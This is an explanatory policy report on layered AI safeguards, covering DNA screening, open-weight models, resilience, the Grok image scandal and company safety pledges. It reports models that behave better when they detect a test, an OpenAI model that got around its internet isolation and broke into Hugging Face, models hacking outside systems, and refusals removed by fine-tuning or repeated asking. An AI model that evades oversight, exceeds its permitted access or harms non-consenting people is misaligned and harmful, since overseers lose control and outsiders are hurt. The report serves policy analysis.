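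Multiplying the miss rates of separate safeguards gives a poor estimate of how many attackers would get past all of them. Anthropic's improved filter missed 5% of automated attacks and the patched screening software missed 3% of the likelier designs, which multiply to 0.15%. But the 5% covers attempts to trick a chatbot, while the 3% covers proteins from specialised design tools, which a chatbot filter does not cover. Neither figure is the share of real attackers who would succeed. A person who used a design tool directly might never encounter the chatbot's safeguards, so the later layers would have to work without them.

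### Who has to screen DNA orders?

Nucleic acid screening in the United States began as a voluntary practice. After scientists chemically synthesised poliovirus in 2002, private organisations looked for ways to prevent misuse, and in the mid-2000s they developed screening software for synthesis companies (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). In April 2024 the White House required recipients of federal life sciences research funding to use companies that screen. In May 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to revise or replace those rules, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office.

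The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. It will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes several improvements:

- Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers, which have to check their customers and keep records for at least eight years.
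- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, will write the standards and test both the suppliers and their screening software. The earlier framework relied on a patchwork of suppliers' own declarations.
- Newly covered benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Violations can cost a researcher federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

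These rules provide for inspection of the screening software and give institutions a reason to care whether their suppliers use it. But privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. A supplier that serves both public and private customers might screen everyone for convenience, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to require every supplier to screen. Bills on screening were pending in both chambers in mid-November, and major American synthesis companies had endorsed legislation covering the entire US market.

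Machines already in laboratories are another gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies to new benchtop machines and only encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news article based on coverage in *Science*). Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but warns that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money to do it.

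The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". NIST will check DNA screening, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works with AI developers on testing their models. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, warns that the Trump administration's proposed budget cuts threaten both bodies. Such cuts could be a common cause of failure, weakening the government expertise behind both safeguards even though different companies operate them using different techniques.

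The British government published voluntary guidance on gene synthesis screening in 2024. By January 2026, the European Commission had included such screening in proposed biotechnology legislation, according to a briefing from ARI (2026), an American organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. A Commission proposal does not bind suppliers until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it. Inspectors cannot enforce voluntary guidance or a proposal, so the new American policy goes further on checking, although it covers only part of the American market.

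*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening if they need it to sell to American customers. This would extend coverage without waiting for an international agreement. It would do less to reach suppliers that do not want American customers, and a determined attacker might look for those suppliers.

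Cheaper technology could also reduce the political will needed to pass a law. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes free, automated screening that also works with benchtop machines and protects the privacy of orders. Governments that fear putting their own companies at a disadvantage might be more willing to require a check that costs almost nothing. They would still have to pass the law, and someone would have to investigate the orders that the system flags.

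Sentinel Bio, which funds work against biological threats, has proposed that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Even if the industry met the first target, almost a fifth of suppliers could lack one or both checks. Those suppliers might handle few orders, but an attacker can choose where to order, so the share of orders screened is a poor measure of the risk. The plan tries to deal with this by keeping attackers unsure which suppliers would let a dangerous order through. This secrecy may discourage attackers from switching suppliers, but it also makes it harder for the public to see whether coverage is improving.

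### The evidence for layers

Clare and colleagues report that layering safeguards makes AI systems more robust, and that attacks on these systems' safeguards have become more difficult. They also report that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use. These findings support using several safeguards, but they do not show how often the safeguards fail together. Testing each safeguard separately cannot show this either, because two filters that each miss 10% of attacks might miss the same attacks or completely different ones.

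Different tests can share a weakness. According to Clare and colleagues, it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the developer's own evaluators, hired red-teamers and outside auditors could all reach the same wrong conclusion. Reports of incidents after release would help because they do not depend on how the model behaved in a test.

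Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the document from the second Singapore conference, identify another reason that safeguards might fail together. Developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI systems, including in safety evaluations. If the overseer and the system it checks were trained similarly, they may have similar blind spots. A company with several automated reviewers could then get much less protection than it would expect from their number.

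The document also gives a more pessimistic assessment of biological and chemical safeguards than Anthropic's tests of its own filter suggest. It states that people can "consistently" circumvent the safeguards on models with dangerous capabilities in these fields. Both assessments could be right, because a strong filter at one company is little evidence of protection at others. Coverage is therefore again as important as the performance of the best filter.

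Because prevention has gaps, Bengio and colleagues added societal resilience as a fourth main area of research, alongside risk assessment, safer development and control of systems in use. They place DNA screening in this area. Gronvall also calls for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, since screening is only one of many measures. Vaccines and prepared hospitals would help in a natural pandemic as well as a deliberate one, and could still help if an attacker had fooled a chatbot or a DNA supplier. However, they could not prevent the first infections, and they could be weak when needed if public health had long been neglected.

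Researchers still find it hard to estimate how much protection the whole chain gives. Clare and colleagues say it is difficult to judge how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still hold back people who want biological or chemical weapons. Researchers could safely measure part of the overlap in the safeguards' failures by running the same harmless substitute tasks through a model's safeguards, a DNA supplier's customer check and its screening software, and recording which cases each one missed. NIST's planned tests of suppliers and software could provide the DNA results, if NIST gets the money to run them. AI developers would have to provide the results for their models' safeguards and let the testers compare the two sets of failures.

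## What can protect people when safeguards can be removed from a model?

A company that keeps its model's weights private can later add a filter, close an abuser's account or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, these measures affect only people who use its own service. Anyone else can run a copy on their own computers, where the company cannot see what they ask.

### How safeguards come off

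A filter like Anthropic's biological weapons classifier runs outside the model, so someone who downloads the weights can simply leave it out.

Refusal training changes a model's weights, so its effects are included in any copy of the model. But users can change the weights again through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. This costs far less than building a model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer consistently undid earlier attempts to make safeguards permanent, probably because those attempts trained models to withhold information without removing it from the weights.

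Attackers may not even need to fine-tune a model to get past its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but its testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Publishing a safer version later does not solve this, because people can keep and share the old one. Honest users also benefit from having their own copy. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company, and the supplier cannot change or withdraw the hospital's copy.

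### The delay between closed and open models

The most capable models have so far been closed, so a new ability usually becomes available without safeguards some months after a company first develops it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports a delay of 4 to 7 months for hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The two ends of that range come from different tests. On 70 short tasks that each tested a particular skill, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack through a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this attack as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than short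 tasks, and nobody was defending the simulated networks. Both tests cover only hacking. Participants at the second Singapore conference put the delay at 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) updated the comparison in December. The delay was about the same, but open-weight models had become much better at hacking because the closed models they were following had improved. Defenders therefore have about as long as before to prepare for a greater danger.

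### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If fine-tuning brings back knowledge a model already has, a developer could try to keep the model from ever acquiring it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several language models from scratch with the same design but different training data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

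A simple program first searched the training documents for terms associated with dangerous biology, and about 92% passed. The strict version of the filter discarded the rest. In a milder version, a classifier rechecked the flagged documents for the final stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The researchers then asked the models harmless questions on subjects related to biological weapons. The researchers first had to fix the standard multiple-choice test, because a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest of four answers. On a harder version, in which the models could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

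The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the filtered subjects. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best earlier safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts how a model processes dangerous subjects. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge.

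This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive in an open-weight model, but the attack lasted only about 17 hours on two specialised processors, and a determined attacker could continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to obtain than computing power, because the harmless material and tests they used cost over $200,000 to create. A government could easily afford that, though the expense might stop an amateur.

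The filtered models could also answer questions about dangerous topics well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, so a model with a search tool might look up what it had never learned. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the passage could read it without the model's help. That is reassuring for a small model that repeats one fact, but less so for a powerful one that could combine hundreds of scattered papers into a plan.

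The study does not establish whether filtering works as well in the largest models, which might infer the missing facts from the rest of biology. Filtering also seems to work only for precise knowledge. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, it did not reliably become harder to make their models produce toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model can produce abusive language without specialised facts.

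### Why hacking is harder to leave out

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried something similar to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before it released the model's weights. Maier (2026) summarises the company's account in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot noticed that the model became better at exploiting software flaws as its training expanded, and traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in a later stage. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

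Moonshot then compared versions of the model on an internal test of writing working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each version had three attempts at each task. The version trained on all the data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

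The additional training had therefore raised the score by 57.5 percentage points, and removing the security data reduced that gain by about a sixth. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, because the released version failed at 19% of tasks instead of 9.5%. The higher failure rate would matter to an attacker with one chance at one target, but most attackers can try again or choose someone else.

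The result is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because Moonshot started filtering much later. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which had already been through its main training. Hacking also depends heavily on general programming skill, and a company that removed that skill would have little left to sell. Moonshot's comparison cannot separate these two explanations. That would require training a model from scratch without security material and testing how well it could still hack. The comparison also does not show how much fine-tuning a user would need to restore the lost 9.5 points.

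Moonshot defended the release by saying that its open-weight models should not extend what AI can already do in hacking. It said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open access would help people check old software that rarely gets a security review. AISI's December tests roughly support the claim about timing. K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three simulated networks, and neither completed the hardest one.

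Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, adds that K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. On one network, it completed the attack in three of ten attempts. Mythos 5, which AISI tested with the model's safeguards switched off, completed it in two of ten. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better.

Moonshot's principle delays the release of new capabilities but doesn't limit how powerful they can be. If closed models keep improving, a developer could follow the principle and still publish every new hacking ability a few months later.

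### Reducing harm outside the model

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling which models exist and who has them becomes less feasible as more developers can build them, and that such control can block useful applications along with harmful ones. They propose that governments and companies also work on adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. Their framework groups adaptive measures by the point at which they interrupt the harm.

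| Purpose | When the measure works | If criminals use AI to attack a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harmful use | Before the attack | Police and courts make the crime riskier, so fewer people try it |
| Defend against it | During the attack, before serious damage | Updated software and intrusion alarms stop the attackers |
| Remedy its effects | After the first damage | Backups and paper procedures let staff keep treating patients |

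These measures work the same way whether the attackers used a closed model, an open-weight model or no AI at all, and they don't require the developer's cooperation. But the hospital has to pay for the alarms and backups, even though it gained nothing from the model's release and had no say in it.

Bernardi and colleagues want society to repeatedly assess new risks, choose and carry out responses, and check whether those responses worked. They see resilience as the ability to keep doing this as AI changes, so it depends on the staff who notice a new kind of attack as well as the equipment that stops it.

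A sharp rise in misuse, particularly in hacking and AI-made sexual images, helped persuade participants at the second Singapore conference to make societal resilience its own area of research. They still listed filtering training data as a priority, because it is currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

### Resilience or restriction?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that governments should generally prefer resilience to keeping powerful models in a few hands. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades because people and organisations needed time to adopt them.

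Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often lacks the information to recognise misuse. The same persuasive email could be used for marketing or fraud. An email provider can see that the sender is new and has written to thousands of strangers, and a browser can block the fraudulent website. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be placed at these later points, where they also work against people who don't use AI.

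They also think restrictions would be hard to enforce and could make society more fragile. If everyone depended on two or three permitted models, a flaw in one could affect a large part of the economy at once. On hacking, they point out that earlier tools for automatically finding software flaws have tended to help defenders more than attackers.

This case is strong for harms that are common, limited and repeated, such as fraud. A bank can learn from this month's thefts and lose less next month. The case is much weaker for harms that arrive too fast or are too large to absorb. Britain began vaccinating the public against Covid-19 in December 2020, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was extraordinarily fast for a new vaccine, but more than 1.5 million people worldwide had already died, according to official counts. A society that responded equally well to an engineered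 virus could still suffer terribly, so barriers such as DNA synthesis screening would remain valuable.

Restriction and resilience also depend on each other. A delay of 4 to 7 months gives a software company time to repair urgent flaws before attackers get an unrestricted model, but it is too short for a health service to train more nurses. The delay is most useful if defenders know about it in advance and have the money and staff to use it.

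### Finding flaws and repairing them

Software companies had such a warning in April 2026. Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. The company's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to the model so they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the project's cost at more than $100 million.

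Defenders had a head start of only about seven months before anyone could download a model with similar skill at attacking networks. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5, which followed Mythos Preview in June, as a modest improvement on it in hacking tests. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November, and AISI found the model comparable to Mythos 5. AISI's comparison does not show whether K3.1 Pro is equally good at discovering unknown flaws, so the head start may have been longer for that skill.

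Finding a software flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone repairs it. A programmer has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a correction and check that it breaks nothing else. Then every organisation that uses the software has to install the new version. Participants at the Singapore conference reported that new AI models had increased the number of real flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%. With that increase, a small team that could just keep up with 20 valid reports a month would receive more than 220, and would leave more than 200 flaws unrepaired each month unless it got more help. AI can write many of the corrections, but a person still has to decide whether each one can be trusted.

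Releasing a repair can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack organisations that have not yet updated. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to lock computers around the world. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 34% of National Health Service trusts in England, and that the infected organisations were running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. The health department had sent warnings but had no formal way to check whether hospitals had acted on them.

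WannaCry involved no AI, but it is good evidence that a technical fix can fail for lack of management. A hospital cannot always update a scanner quickly, because staff may have to take it out of use and the manufacturer may have to approve the change. Giving software companies more early access would not have solved this. The hospitals needed people to install the update, and someone in authority needed to know which hospitals had not installed it.

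Epoch AI reports that some sceptics think fears about Mythos were exaggerated, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and its launch caused no catastrophe. This is some evidence that existing defences are better than pessimists expected. But GPT-5.5 was a closed model, so OpenAI could still watch for misuse and close accounts. Its launch is therefore weak evidence about the safety of an equally capable model that anyone can run in private.

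### Replacing encryption

Encryption is a useful test of resilience because researchers prepared a replacement before the danger arrived. Much of the cryptography that protects websites, payments and software updates relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. In August 2024 NIST published its first three "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different problems.

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards. Protection therefore depends largely on how quickly everyone switches to those standards, and most official target dates are years away.

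| Who set the date | What it covers | Target |
|---|---|---|
| US National Security Agency (2022, later updated) | New equipment for national security systems | January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) | Their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre (2025) | The most important systems of British organisations | 2031 |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre (2025) | All remaining systems | 2035 |
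| White House (2022) | Most of the risk to US federal systems | 2035 |

Governments chose these dates with quantum computers in mind. If AI finds practical attacks that work on ordinary computers, 2035 could be far too late. Even a quick switch would not protect everything, because spies can store encrypted messages today and read them once they can break the encryption.

Organisations mostly have to pay for their own switch. In 2024 the White House estimated that the US government's switch would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, excluding national security systems. The British dates are guidance, so a company doesn't break the law just by missing them.

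Progress on post-quantum cryptography has depended on how many people had to act. By October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic passing through Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, used post-quantum encryption. A few browser makers and network companies had switched it on by default, so most users never had to make a decision. Digital signatures, which prove that a website or software update is genuine, were far behind. Replacing them requires certificate issuers, device makers and website operators all to change their systems. Some older industrial machines cannot run the new software, so their owners would have to replace them.

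The new standards could have weaknesses too. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for a later post-quantum standard, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Organisations now replacing their encryption would be wise to build systems that let them replace it again.

### Shared plans for an emergency

Responding to a serious attack could require an AI developer, a cloud company, a power supplier and several government agencies to work together. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies' frontier safety frameworks concentrate on preventing harm and leave this joint response largely unplanned. Officials and executives might not discuss who should do what until a crisis is under way.

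Mengesha thinks this gap has an economic cause. A company that pays for emergency staff and drills bears the whole cost, while the benefits go to everyone, including its competitors. Fixed plans also leave managers less freedom to change their minds. Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. In experiments based on climate change, groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster, and cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much was enough. AI companies and governments are in a similar position because they disagree about which level of risk is unacceptable.

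Other dangerous fields assign these responsibilities in advance. Under the International Health Regulations, for example, governments must report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time. For AI, Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority, with a library of possible emergencies. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan specifying what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority could then spot plans that conflicted, or a service that everyone expected someone else to shut down. Companies with good plans might get easier access to public contracts, and those that failed to act when their plans required it could lose a deposit.

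Nobody has tested this registry, and an organisation may submit a well-written plan without the money to carry it out. Drills would help reveal this. The plans would also be valuable to attackers, so the authority would have to restrict who could read them, making it harder for the public to judge their quality. Mengesha proposes the registry in addition to prevention, which he still considers the better investment against risks to humanity's survival. He argues that some prevention will fail, and that an extra hour of planning may then do more good if several organisations spend it together.

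## Why do companies leave known safeguards unused, and do voluntary pledges help?

Mengesha points out that when one company pays for emergency planning, everyone benefits. The same applies to safeguards inside a product. An example with invented numbers shows why a company might leave out a safeguard that is clearly worth having.

Two rival companies sell similar AI products. Each product will do 10 units of harm unless its maker adds a safeguard, which costs 3. The company suffers only 1 of the 10, perhaps through complaints and lawsuits, and other people suffer the rest. The safeguard also puts off some customers, so if only one company adds it, that company loses 2 in sales to its rival. The table gives one company's result in each case.

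| | Its rival adds the safeguard | Its rival leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| It adds the safeguard | −3 | −5 |
| It leaves the safeguard out | +1 | −1 |

Each company does better by 4 if it leaves the safeguard out, whatever its rival does. So neither adds it, and their products do 20 units of harm, all of which the two companies could have prevented for a total of 6.

Competition accounts for only half of that gap of 4. The other half is the difference between the 3 a company would spend on the safeguard and the 1 it would save. Even an enforceable agreement to use the safeguard would not appeal to these two companies, since each would end up at −3 instead of −1.

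The answer changes if the company suffers more of the harm. If its share of the harm is between 3 and 5, a company deciding alone still leaves the safeguard out, but both companies would gain from a binding agreement. Above 5, each would add the safeguard without an agreement. Agreements between companies are therefore more promising for harms that threaten the companies than for harms to outsiders.

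An outside penalty can work in either case. Here a company must expect to lose more than 4 by leaving the safeguard out. If inspectors catch one breach in ten, the fine has to exceed 40. If they catch one in two, a fine above 8 is enough, so the inspectors' capacity matters as much as the size of the fine.

Even if the safeguard cost nothing, each company would still do better by 1 without it, because the safeguard reduces sales. The same problem affects any safeguard that blocks something customers want.

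### Racing to be first

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the competitive half of the problem as a race between several teams to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety. If it wins, disaster is certain at safety level 0 and impossible at 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

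Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, so winning is worth about *s* − *d* to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower stays behind as long as that is at least as good, which works out as:

*s* ≤ *d* / *e*

A leader who takes more care than this tempts the follower to skip precautions and overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.4 without creating that temptation, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If each team thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster, enmity (*e*) is 1 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

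Having more competing teams can make the danger worse. More surprisingly, letting teams know how close their rivals are can also make it worse, because they then have more reason to take risks than if they had to guess.

In this model, a disaster ruins every team, so they would all gain from an enforceable promise to be careful. In the two-company example, most of the harm falls on outsiders, so the companies would refuse such a promise. Real AI companies risk causing both kinds of harm, and a pledge that addresses one may do nothing about the other.

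Both models leave out pressures that can favour safety. A company with a good reputation has more to lose from a scandal. Some customers want reliability, and if a safeguard won 2 in sales instead of losing 2, the gap of 4 in the example would disappear. Staff also have influence, because experienced AI researchers are scarce and can leave. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, said publicly that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic.

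Customers push hardest for safety when they suffer the failures themselves. A bank will complain if its AI agent loses money. But a customer who uses AI to alter a stranger's photograph has little reason to complain, because he gets what he asked for and the stranger is the one hurt.

### Sexualised images made without consent

Participants at the second Singapore conference singled out child safety and image-based abuse as an area where the science is "comparatively mature". Developers can remove abuse material from training data, train a model to refuse to undress people, and run a classifier over each generated image before the user sees it. The participants said the main obstacles were standardisation, adoption and the ease with which people can remove safeguards. The ease of removal is partly a technical problem, especially for open-weight models, but it does not explain why a company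 would run its own service without adequate safeguards.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is the best-known example. xAI also owned the social network X, and in late December 2025 X added a button that let users edit any picture on the site with Grok. Users could also reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini or see-through underwear. Grok posted the result publicly, where she and everyone who knew her could see it.

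The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, analysed a random sample of 20,000 of the about 4.6 million pictures that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool sorted the pictures, and staff checked those that seemed to show children. About 65% of the sample were sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. From this, the group estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

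The sample is large enough that chance error in the 65% is small, but the figure depends heavily on the definition used. The group counted people in swimwear or underwear and did not establish whether they had consented. *The New York Times*, which counted only women, estimated that at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million pictures made in nine days were sexualised, or 41%. Neither figure measures how many pictures were made without consent, and both exclude pictures made privately in the separate Grok app.

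Authorities in several countries reacted within days, and xAI changed Grok twice.

| January 2026 | Pressure from governments | Change to Grok on X |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India gives X 72 hours to act; French ministers report pictures to prosecutors | |
| 8–9 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its records on Grok | Only paying subscribers can make or edit pictures by asking Grok in a post |
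| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opens an investigation | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation | X says Grok will no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, for any user |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation | |

So many authorities acted at once that nobody can tell which had the most influence, and advertisers, app stores and bad publicity may also have contributed. But both changes followed official intervention, and the first left the tool available to anyone who paid.

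The later change did not fully work either. Nine Reuters reporters uploaded pictures of themselves and each other to Grok and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later in the month. The reporters tried the same or very similar requests on Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Meta's Llama, and all three refused.

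That comparison is good evidence for the claim about adoption, because three competitors used a safeguard that handled these requests, and xAI did not apply it properly even after the scandal. The competitors' safeguards were imperfect, since *Wired* had reported in December that people could also get bikini pictures from Google's and OpenAI's tools with the right wording.

The comparison also doesn't fit the two-company example, which predicts that every company will leave the safeguard out. Google and OpenAI had more to lose than xAI from leaving it out, because schools and large businesses buy their products. Musk had promoted Grok as less restricted than its rivals, and its image generator already had a "spicy" mode for adult content. Stricter filters meant giving up part of what made Grok different.

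The European Union has since given companies a stronger legal reason to include these safeguards. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese news article about EU enforcement, reports that AI systems that generate explicit content without a person's consent, or child sexual abuse material, became illegal on 2 December 2026. The ban is part of a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act, but it was not in the Commission's original draft of November 2025, which was written before the scandal.

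Companies that break the Act's prohibitions risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. How well these fines deter companies depends on the chance of detection. Anyone could see the pictures Grok posted on X, but an inspector would have to search for a small "nudify" app that sends its pictures only to the customer. The ban is days old, so there is no evidence yet of its effect.

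### Were the incidents preventable?

The Singapore participants claimed that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and their claim covers far more than images. They concluded that developers need stronger incentives and accountability as well as better methods.

Grok fits this description, as do the break-ins from Anthropic's supposedly closed test environments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that *The New York Times* found OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

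Other incidents are harder to attribute to unused safeguards. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that an OpenAI model got around a safeguard OpenAI had adopted to isolate it from the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A better-built version of the safeguard might have held, but counting that version among "existing methods" would mean including methods that nobody had yet applied successfully to that model.

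Hindsight also makes prevention look easier. After an incident, investigators know which of many possible checks would have caught it, but a company has to pay for all of them in advance or guess which it will need. A fair test is whether competent people at the time regarded the missing precaution as standard. Grok's safeguards clearly fail that test, since its main competitors already had better ones. A closed network for hacking tests also seems an obvious requirement. The answer is less certain for the Hugging Face incident.

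### Promises to the White House in 2023

If companies leave safeguards unused because of competition and because outsiders bear the harm, a public promise might help by putting the companies' reputations at stake. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024.

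In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the 16 companies had done. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had hired outsiders for red-teaming, and looked for answers in the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every answer, agreed on about three quarters of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

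The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies.

Companies did best on promises that required little of them. All 16 described what their models could do, which they also do when advertising them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public safety information with the government. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero.

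These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company might protect its weights well and sensibly keep quiet about how. Some of the 11 hardly develop their own models, and Meta, also among the 11, was publishing its weights anyway. The scores may also be too generous in places, because Wang and colleagues gave a point for any constructive step, even if the company undermined it elsewhere.

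The study also did not measure what companies were doing before the pledge. OpenAI might have done the same things without it, so its 83% cannot be credited to the pledge. Wang and colleagues attribute this limitation partly to the commitments' lack of any way to monitor them. They recommend that future pledges define exactly what counts as fulfilment, suit the companies that sign them, and require evidence that the public can check.

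### How strong are the safety frameworks?

Many companies went further and published frontier safety frameworks, most of them after governments secured promises to do so at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 weighted criteria to compare 12 of these documents with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

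Comparing AI companies' commitments with each other is more useful than comparing them with nuclear power, against which a young industry would probably score badly however hard it tried. An AI company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Score from copying the best of every company | Median company |
|---|---|---|
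| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 75% | 20% |
| Safeguards and other responses to risk | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest in governance. A company can appoint a risk officer or bring in internal auditors without discovering anything new about how language models work, yet more than half of the frameworks gave internal auditors no role. Risk analysis has the lowest ceiling, as expected where the science is less developed. This pattern is stronger evidence that companies leave known safeguards unused than the low overall scores are, although promising a risk officer is easier than giving one real power.

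The frameworks also leave companies a lot of room to change their minds. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" in the passages on major decisions like pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. Several companies measure the risk of a model against what competitors have already released. If they all do that, one careless release can lower the standard for everyone.

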